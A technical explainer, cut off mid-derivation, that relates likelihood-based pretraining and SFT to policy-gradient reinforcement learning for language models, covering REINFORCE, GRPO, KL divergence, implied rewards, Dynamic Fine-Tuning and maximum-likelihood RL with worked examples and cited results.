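# How likelihood-based pretraining and reward-weighted post-training of language models are related

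## Pretraining, post-training and the terms needed

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, they feed the network a vast amount of existing text and adjust its parameters to make this text more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training trains the base model to follow instructions, write working code or carry out long tasks. Much of post-training today is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs and a person, another model or a program scores them. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and, in most methods, low-scoring ones less probable.

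The update rules for pretraining and reinforcement learning look similar, although pretraining works by imitation and reinforcement learning by trial and error. Judging how significant the similarity is requires some vocabulary and a little calculus.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a list of 250,624 tokens. Given the text so far, the network outputs one probability for each token on the list. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of a whole output:

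$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the part of the output before token $t$, and $\theta$ the network's parameters. If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.18. A special token marks the end, so the model is a distribution over complete outputs as well as over next tokens. The reinforcement learning term for such a distribution is *policy*, hence the letter $\pi$.

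Pretraining is maximum likelihood: it looks for the parameters that make the training text most probable. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so developers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For documents $y$ from a corpus $D$, the loss and its gradient are

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

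where $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the document's tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same expression without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise. Many texts call the loss cross-entropy. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ has a name too, the *score function*. It is the direction in parameter space in which the log-probability of $y$ rises fastest, and each training step moves the parameters a little way along the average of these vectors over a batch of text.

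At each position, the network computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores to probabilities that sum to one. One such step along the gradient of the log-probability raises the raw score of the token that actually came next, in proportion to one minus its current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. It therefore lowers a likely alternative the most, even one that would have been an equally good continuation, and that alternative's score rises again only when the token comes next elsewhere in the data.

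Two later stages keep this loss and change the data. In *K2-Horizon*, midtraining "continues the same objective" on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text, with more long documents, reasoning, code and records of models using tools. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on prompts paired with chosen answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned one answers Paris. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. They also use lower learning rates in SFT. The peak rate for the OLMo 2 models was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

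### Reward and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning replaces the example answer with a *reward*, a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. In language-model training, rewards come from two main sources.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, developers train a *reward model* to predict which output people prefer, and that model's score serves as the reward. OpenAI established this pattern with InstructGPT in 2022. According to Lambert, its developers fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 examples, trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the output instead, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against tests. The reward is then often just 1 or 0. The *Mellum2 Technical Report*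 (2026) explains that the developers chose RLVR because the answer to every prompt could be checked unambiguously, so they did not need a reward model, "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

The aim in either case is to raise the expected reward over the model's own outputs. For one prompt that is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a list of 250,624 tokens there are about 10⁵⁴ different outputs of only ten tokens. Sampling gets round the problem, provided the gradient can take the form of an average over samples, and a short identity puts it in that form. By the chain rule, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and therefore $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. This is the *log-derivative identity*. Substituting it gives

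$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the *policy gradient*. To estimate it, we sample outputs (*rollouts*), multiply the score function of each by its reward, and take the average. This is the simplest estimator, called REINFORCE. Because the reward is only a multiplier, it doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can come from a test suite or a human judgement.

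REINFORCE is noisy. Suppose every reward lies between 10 and 11. Each sampled output then gets a strong push upwards, and the small differences that matter only emerge after a great many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the output. On average this changes nothing, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

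The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The reward minus the baseline, $r - b$, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an output did than the baseline. When the baseline is the average reward, training makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. If two of eight sampled answers to a problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25.

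In that example, the baseline is not independent of the output, because each answer's own reward is part of the average. Lambert shows that comparing each answer with the average of the *other* answers removes this dependence exactly, and that the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which is 8/7 for a group of eight.

The two most widely used extensions of this estimator are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO, the standard method of early RLHF, takes several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts and estimates the baseline with a second trained network. It sets a token's gradient to zero once the ratio of its new probability to its old one has passed a set limit in the intended direction. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt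 as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which also changes the relative weight of prompts of different difficulty. In the example above, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become about 1.73 and −0.58.

### Pass rates and where the samples come from

When the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on a prompt equals the probability that one sampled output is correct. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the *pass rate*, $p$. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct:

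$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A problem with a pass rate of 1% has a pass@100 of about 63%. Pass@1 and pass@100 can rank models in opposite orders. For example, one model might always solve half the problems in a test and never solve the other half, while another solves each problem 30% of the time. The first scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@100, while the second scores 30% at pass@1 and practically 100% at pass@100. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large $k$, or *coverage*, as a rough gauge of what a model can produce at all, and pass@1 as a gauge of what it usually produces.

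The policy gradient is an average over samples from the current model. Training on such samples is *on-policy*, and training on samples from any other source is *off-policy*, so pretraining on text that people wrote is off-policy. Lambert notes that work on human preferences often uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include outputs from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

Strictly on-policy training takes a lot of compute because every gradient step makes the previous samples out of date. The standard correction for slightly old samples multiplies each one by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford lecture slides from 2026, points out that the ratio for a whole sequence is a product over its steps, so it can become extremely large or small when the sequence is long. For example, a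 ratio of 1.01 at every token gives a ratio of about 21,000 over a thousand tokens. One way to manage this problem is to limit the per-token ratios, as PPO does.

### Two ways to measure distance from a target

Another way to describe training is by the distribution it moves the model towards. The usual measure of the gap between a target distribution $q$ and the model $\pi$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions:

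$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right], \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

Forward KL averages over the target's samples. If the model gives almost no probability to an output that the target often produces, the log of the probability ratio is very large, and so is the divergence. Reverse KL averages over the model's samples, so an output that the model never produces contributes nothing, however common it is in the target. Reverse KL is large when the model puts probability on outputs that the target almost never produces.

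The effect appears when we compare two models of a target that has two peaks, or *modes*, at outputs A and B and very little probability on C. One model puts nearly all its probability on A, and the other spreads its probability evenly.

| | A | C | B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | | |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Even model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

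Forward KL is lower for the even model, which covers both modes but produces C a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow model, which misses B but seldom produces anything bad. Forward KL is therefore commonly called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". The contrast arises only when the model cannot match the target or has not yet done so, since both divergences are zero at a perfect match.

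Reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence as a penalty. Developers freeze a copy of the model from before the run, called the *reference model*, and subtract a multiple of the policy's divergence from that copy from the reward, to keep the policy from drifting too far. Lambert reports that many RLVR runs now switch this penalty off. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) showed in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the intuition behind the mode-covering and mode-seeking labels does not necessarily carry over to this kind of penalty. They found that when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn the same reward, either direction of KL tends to define a target concentrated on a single high-reward region.

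### The order of the stages

The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example, because their developers published the whole sequence. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these figures for the version with 32 billion parameters, most of it trained on 512 or 1,024 processors:

| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount or time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing text | 5.5 trillion tokens, about 45 days |
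| Midtraining | Curated text, including worked problems | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 100 billion tokens, about 1 day |
| SFT | Chosen answers | About 2 days |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | Several days, with interruptions |
| RLVR | The model's own scored outputs | About 5 days, later 21 more |

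The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

Pretraining, then SFT, then reinforcement learning is a common order, but some developers do things differently. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, those who train for checkable reasoning or agent work often skip preference tuning. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the developers ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, merged the five sets of weights, and did SFT last.

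Post-training's compute is also growing relative to pretraining's. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek's R1, the model that made RLVR famous in early 2025, used 147,000 processor-hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. The 21 extra days for Olmo 3, on 224 processors, used more than a tenth as much processor time as its main pretraining phase.

Sources differ in how sharply they separate this growing stage from earlier training. *Controllable AI* (2026) emphasises that earlier stages fit fixed targets, whereas reinforcement learning optimises the model over its own outputs. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", because it can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes. The Stanford slides describe the policy gradient as the gradient of imitation "but weighted by reward", which suggests that very little changes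 except the data and a multiplier. These descriptions are compatible, but they leave open the main question of whether pretraining and reinforcement learning are two kinds of learning or one kind with different data and weights.

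## The form the two gradients share

The maximum-likelihood gradient and the policy gradient are both weighted averages of score functions. One expression covers them:

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, w(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the outputs. The weight $w$ sets how hard training pushes an output's log-probability, and whether up or down. In pretraining, $\mu$ is the corpus, the prompt is empty and every document has weight 1. In REINFORCE, $\mu$ is the current model and the weight is the reward. Other methods differ from these two in the same two places:

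| Method | Source of the outputs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, midtraining | Corpus | 1 |
| SFT | Chosen answers | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | The model | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | The model | $r - b$ |
| GRPO, before clipping | The model | $(r - \text{group mean}) / \text{group standard deviation}$ |
| Matching a teacher $q$ on the model's own outputs | The model | $\log (q / \pi_\theta)$ |

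*Advantages and Where to Find (Divergences over) Them*, a technical note, describes the on-policy methods as one gradient with different advantages. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) extends this description to SFT, treating it as an off-policy policy gradient in which every token of the example has an advantage of 1.

With a reward of 1 for correct samples and 0 for wrong ones, and no baseline, REINFORCE raises the log-probability of the correct samples, and the wrong ones contribute nothing to the gradient. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same when it trains on correct answers that the model has just produced, as in rejection sampling.

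### An example with one correct answer

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the model gives probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only B is correct. The model has one raw score, or *logit*, for each answer, and the gradient of $\log \pi(B)$ with respect to the logits follows the same rule as for single tokens. The expected reward is simply $\pi(B)$, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is 0.2 times as large:

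| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of the log-likelihood of B | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Gradient of expected reward | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |

The two gradients point in the same direction, and the reward-weighted gradient equals the likelihood gradient multiplied by the pass rate. Four samples in five are wrong, so they receive no reward and contribute nothing to the reward-weighted gradient. The fifth is B, which contributes exactly the likelihood gradient.

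The difference in size matters a good deal. After one step of size 1 on the logits, the probability of B is about 0.50 with likelihood training and 0.25 with expected reward. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, the expected-reward gradient would be a thousand times smaller than the likelihood gradient. (Some researchers therefore treat reinforcement learning as an approximation to maximum likelihood.)

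The two directions agree only because the example has one prompt and one correct answer. With several prompts, the gradient of expected reward multiplies each prompt's contribution by its pass rate, which gives more weight to prompts the model already answers well. If C is also correct but the dataset contains only B, likelihood training still lowers the logit of C, while the gradient of expected reward becomes (−0.21, 0.14, 0.07), which raises it.

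### Likelihood training as a policy gradient

In the general form, likelihood training and REINFORCE still sample from different places. A standard trick, importance weighting, removes even that difference on paper. If $q$ is the distribution of the data, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] &= \sum_y q(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{q(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \\
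&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is REINFORCE with the reward $q(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, the probability of the output in the data divided by its probability under the model. This requires only that the model give nonzero probability to every output in the data, which language models do.

de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, stated the result in this form and credited it to Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*. Both papers concern generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real text from generated text. A perfect discriminator's output reveals the ratio of the two probabilities, so Che and colleagues could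 use an estimate of that ratio to weight the generator's own samples. *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) has a very similar policy gradient, whose reward approaches the same ratio as the discriminator approaches the optimum.

In the three-answer example, the data consist only of B, so the implied rewards are 0, 5 and 0. The model samples B one time in five and gets a reward of 5 each time, which cancels the factor of 0.2 that separated the two gradients. In general, the implied reward always averages 1 over the model's samples. With 1 as the baseline, an output's advantage is positive if the model produces it too rarely compared with the data, negative if the model produces it too often, and zero for every output once the model matches the data.

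Nobody could pretrain a language model by sampling in this way. If the tokens of a thousand-token document have a typical probability of 0.3, the whole document has a probability of about 10⁻⁵²³. The model would never sample it, and the reward for doing so would be correspondingly large. A corpus also provides only samples from $q$, not the value of $q$ for the text the model writes. GANs instead learn a reward. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a model from scratch with REINFORCE, using a bounded learned reward for each token rather than the exact ratio. On a set of news sentences it reached a perplexity of 154, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among. An untrained model scored 5,725, and a model trained by maximum likelihood scored 42.

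### The implied reward of a single token

The numbers are less extreme for one token at a time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, treat each next-token prediction as a complete episode with a single action. If $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the token the model picks and $a^*$ the token in the corpus, cross-entropy has the implied reward

$$r(s, a) = \mathrm{sg}\left(\frac{\mathbb{1}[a = a^*]}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right)$$

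The indicator $\mathbb{1}[a = a^*]$ is 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The symbol sg stands for *stop-gradient*, which means treating the value as a constant when differentiating. A corpus token with probability 0.01 gets a reward of 100, but the model would pick it only once in a hundred attempts. All other tokens get zero reward, though they still lose probability because the probabilities must sum to one.

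The paper then changes this reward and pretrains models on the result. For the corpus token, the inverse probability gets an exponent:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta}\right)^{(1 - \pi_\theta)^{\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. When the correct token has a probability of 0.5, its reward is 2 under cross-entropy, 2.28 with $\beta = -0.25$, and 1.63 with $\beta = 0.5$. Negative values of $\beta$ concentrate the model's predictions, while positive values leave them more spread out. Two further variants also assign rewards to wrong tokens. One gives −0.1 to those outside the model's top 100 guesses, and the other gives +0.1 to those inside.

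The researchers pretrained five sizes of model on 500 billion tokens each. Three of the sizes also went through midtraining on 100 billion tokens and then RLVR on mathematics with GRPO. Perplexity ended up at similar levels under all the settings, while the spread of the predictions differed as intended. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning was as follows:

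| Model (parameters) | β = −0.25, more concentrated | β = 0, cross-entropy | β = 0.5, more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 21.3% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| 10 billion, 0.5 billion active | 16.2% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| 20 billion, 1 billion active | 36.1% | 34.8% | 32.4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a more concentrated starting distribution helps reinforcement learning explore, contrary to the common intuition that exploration needs variety. They also found that models pretrained with the higher $\beta$ lost their variety quickly once reinforcement learning began, and that their answers became much shorter. The average accuracy of the two larger models supports the conclusion, but that of the smallest doesn't, because both changes improved it by the same amount. On pass@64, the largest model did best with the spread-out setting, at 68.0% against 67.5% for the concentrated one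 and 65.6% for cross-entropy. The experiment is suggestive at most, because the differences are small and there is only one set of results for each setting.

The experiment also doesn't depend on seeing pretraining as reinforcement learning. According to the paper, changing the reward for the corpus token is equivalent to multiplying the usual cross-entropy loss by a factor that depends on the token's probability. Researchers have adjusted losses this way for years without mentioning rewards. At a probability of 0.5, the factor is 1.14 for the concentrated setting and 0.82 for the spread-out one.

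### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

When SFT has one example answer per prompt, the same algebra gives an implied reward of $1/\pi_\theta$ for exactly that answer and zero for everything else. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this inverse probability makes training overfit rare answers, and that this is a key reason why SFT often generalises less well than reinforcement learning. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, again with a stop-gradient. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) shows that this factor exactly cancels the inverse probability, leaving $\nabla \pi$. DFT therefore does gradient ascent on the probabilities of the example tokens rather than their log-probabilities.

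It takes one changed line of code, and on mathematics the gains were large. The researchers trained on 100,000 worked problems and averaged accuracy over five tests:

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |

When they applied DFT to the smallest model's own correct answers instead, it reached 35.4%, against 32.0% for GRPO.

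These results are good evidence that the new weights help on this kind of data, but much weaker evidence for the explanation. The inverse probability appears only when we rewrite the gradient as an average over the model's samples, and SFT never draws such samples. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) blame the factor for exploding gradients and propose to bound it rather than remove it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes unbounded variance to it. But in SFT as developers run it, the gradient on the correct token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so it can't exceed 1 and doesn't explode at this point in the calculation. SFT does give improbable tokens more weight than DFT does, and that may well be harmful.

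The derivation also doesn't match the method, because it applies to whole answers and the method weights tokens separately. Weighting each answer by its whole probability gives the true policy gradient for a reward of 1 on an exact match. Wu, Zhou and colleagues tried this too, but it left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.8%, slightly below where it started, because the probability of a long answer is so small that almost no training signal remains. Only the token-level version works, and it is not the policy gradient of the exact-match reward.

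*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a plainer account by considering all losses that depend only on the probability $p$ of the correct token. These losses all have the same gradient direction on the logits, the one in the three-answer example, and differ only in a scale that depends on $p$. The scale is 1 for the usual loss, $-\log p$, and $p$ for the loss $-p$, which is essentially DFT. The choice of loss therefore determines how much the model learns from tokens to which it assigns low probability.

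Whether that is wise depends on the model's prior knowledge, which Li and colleagues measured by the average probability the model gave to the training answers before training. This was about 0.8 on mathematics for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 0.5 on medical questions, and about 0.01 on puzzles made of letters drawn with keyboard characters. On mathematics, training with $-p$ worked better than training with $-\log p$ for all four models tested. On the medical questions, the two were close. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after training with $-\log p$ and none after training with $-p$.

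In another test, they kept the ordinary $-\log p$ loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 32.0% on mathematics, against 32.8% with $-p$ and 17.0% with ordinary SFT. Most of DFT's benefit on this data therefore seems to come from skipping unlikely tokens, whether or not the result resembles a policy gradient.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues report a similar limit. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the original model's accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 36.6% after SFT and 30.1% after DFT. A model can't easily learn a new fact if training gives little weight to text the model assigns low probability. According to *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, DFT also moves the model steadily away from its original state, because examples that are already likely get more weight, become even more likely, and increasingly dominate training.

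### The unified estimator

A broader attempt at unification comes from Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*. They write the gradient of every common post-training method as a product of four parts:

$$g = \mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}} \cdot \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \cdot \hat{A} \cdot \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$$

The last part, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$, is the gradient of the output's probability and is the same in all methods. $\hat{A}$ is the advantage. The mask $\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}$ is 0 for updates that might destabilise training, which switches them off as PPO's clipping does, and 1 otherwise. The denominator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a probability that rescales the update. The paper calls it the reference policy, but it is not the frozen reference model used in a KL penalty.

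| Method | Denominator | Advantage | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Current model | 1 | None |
| REINFORCE | Current model | +1 or −1 | None |
| PPO | Model that produced the samples | Estimate from a second network | Clipping |
| GRPO | Model that produced the samples | Reward relative to the group | Clipping |
| SRFT, on demonstrations | 1 | Reward relative to the group | None |

SRFT combines reinforcement learning with example answers from elsewhere. The log-derivative identity turns the four-part product into the general form, with the weight $w = \mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\, \hat{A}\, \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the denominator is the current model, the ratio is 1 and only the advantage remains. When it is an older model, the ratio is the usual correction for slightly old samples. Setting the denominator to 1 leaves a factor of $\pi_\theta$, as DFT does at the token level.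 Lv and colleagues explain that developers of offline methods often choose 1 because they don't know how likely the demonstrations were to be generated. This keeps the numbers stable but introduces a bias.

This breakdown is more informative than the bare general form, because it separates decisions that developers make for different reasons. The paper goes further, however, and maintains that SFT and reinforcement learning optimise a single objective:

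$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - c\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the demonstrations and $c$ is a constant. In the gradient, the combined advantage is $r + c\, q/\pi_\theta$, which adds the implied reward of likelihood training to the real reward. This objective is the sum of the two original objectives, which can be added whether or not they agree. In the example where both B and C are correct and the dataset contains only B, the first term raises the logit of C and the second lowers it. The sum still gives a principled way to train on both signals in one run, which is how the paper uses it.

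### Whether the shared form is trivial

So many methods fit the form that it is worth asking what would not. Let $F$ be any differentiable function of the model's output probabilities. By the chain rule and the log-derivative identity,

$$\nabla_\theta F = \sum_y \frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

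This is a policy gradient with $\partial F / \partial \pi_\theta(y)$ as the reward. For the log-likelihood, the reward is $q/\pi_\theta$. For the negative squared difference between $q$ and the model, it is $2(q - \pi_\theta)$. Training that makes the corpus less probable also follows a policy gradient, with the reward $-q/\pi_\theta$. The form excludes only losses that depend on something other than output probabilities, such as a penalty on the size of the parameters. The gradient of cross-entropy is therefore a policy gradient, but this does not distinguish cross-entropy from other losses that depend only on output probabilities.

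It also stretches the word "reward". When a program checks an answer, the result doesn't depend on how likely the model was to give that answer. The implied reward does depend on it, so it changes after every training step. This is why *Diversity or Precision?* needs its stop-gradient, and why Che and colleagues compute their target from a delayed copy of the generator. Without that precaution the expected reward would be

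$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{q(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \sum_y q(y) = 1$$

for every model, good or bad. Its gradient would be zero, and there would be nothing to learn. Likelihood training can't be the maximisation of this expected reward. It only coincides, at each step, with the policy gradient for a reward that someone has frozen at that step.

Two training methods can share a gradient form and still have different objectives. In likelihood training, the implied advantages shrink to zero as the model approaches the data distribution, and training converges there. With a fixed reward, the advantages reach zero only when all the outputs the model still produces earn the same reward, regardless of the data distribution.

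More than one implied reward can produce likelihood training. Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, derived it from a reinforcement learning objective that also rewards variety. Their implied reward is 1 for an exact copy of the training example and minus infinity for anything else, with no inverse probability, and any finite number could replace the 1. They concluded that likelihood training is brittle because it forbids all exploration beyond the data. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* connects SFT to DPO through another implied reward, concludes that SFT lacks an effective restraint on how far the model moves, and recommends a lower learning rate. These papers all analyze the same underlying algorithm, but each diagnosis depends on the framework used to describe it in terms of reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues call their own reading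 "solely" a theoretical lens. These diagnoses are best treated as hypotheses to test with experiments such as those of Li and colleagues.

Writing both gradients in the same form makes the differences between the methods easy to locate, which is the best reply to the charge that the shared form is trivial. Pretraining and reinforcement learning raise or lower an output's log-probability by the same mechanism, so any difference in their effects must come from the source of the outputs, the weights, or practical settings such as the learning rate.

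The notation also shows when an idea from one setting works differently in the other. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) observes that SFT has an implicit baseline of zero, and proposes using the model's current success rate on the prompt instead. Each example then has a weight of one minus that rate, so training concentrates on prompts that the model still fails. This may be a sensible choice, but it changes how much the model learns from each prompt, because the samples in SFT come from a dataset. In REINFORCE, where the samples come from the model, a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

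The shared form also suggests experiments in which developers vary the source of the answers and their weights separately. They can give weight 1 to correct answers that the model wrote itself, or attach rewards to a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. Comparing these runs with ordinary SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning shows whether the source or the weights are responsible for a given effect.

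## How reward sets the sign and size of the weights

With a reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones, and no baseline, REINFORCE raises the probability of the model's correct outputs just as fine-tuning on them would. Developers still have to decide how much total weight each prompt gets and whether wrong outputs get negative weights.

### The pass rate and its logarithm

Let $p$ be the model's pass rate on a prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of $p$ over prompts, so each prompt contributes $\nabla p$ to the gradient. Likelihood training would instead maximise the average of $\log p$, the log-probability of getting the prompt right by any route. Each prompt would then contribute

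$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla p$$

Maximising the average of $\log p$ is equivalent to maximising the product of the pass rates. A model that always solves one problem and never solves another has the same average pass rate as a model that solves each half the time. But the product is 0 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, so maximising likelihood strongly favours the second.

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues made this comparison in *From Language to Programs* (2017), before reinforcement learning was used on large language models. They trained a parser to turn English instructions into short programs. Their data gave the correct end state but not the program, so the likelihood of an example was the total probability of all programs that reached that state. They showed that the gradients of expected reward and likelihood have the same form. Expected reward weights each successful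 program by its probability under the model. Likelihood divides these weights by their total, so they sum to 1 for every example, however rarely the model succeeds.

With the same search procedure, likelihood weights gave accuracies of 48.3%, 34.3% and 33.5% in three test domains, while expected-reward weights gave 0.0%, 0.6% and 0.0%. These results exaggerate the difference between the two weightings, because ordinary REINFORCE with its own sampling and some added random exploration reached 44.6%, 37.3% and 33.9%.

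Dividing by the total also doesn't change the relative weights of successful outputs for the same prompt, which matters when some of them succeed by luck. In this dataset, an average of at least 1,600 programs per example reached the right end state, but almost all of them did not do what the instruction meant. If a lucky program is 100 times as probable as the intended one, it gets about 99% of their combined weight under either objective. When Guu and colleagues instead gave all successful programs equal weight, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 42.4% in one domain and fell from 34.3% to 23.5% in another.

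### Reinforcement learning as the first term of a series

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* applies the likelihood objective to language models under the name MaxRL. The derivation starts from the standard series for the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent samples all fail, which is one minus pass@k. Taking gradients therefore gives

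$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k = \nabla\, \text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \nabla\, \text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \nabla\, \text{pass@}3 + \dots$$

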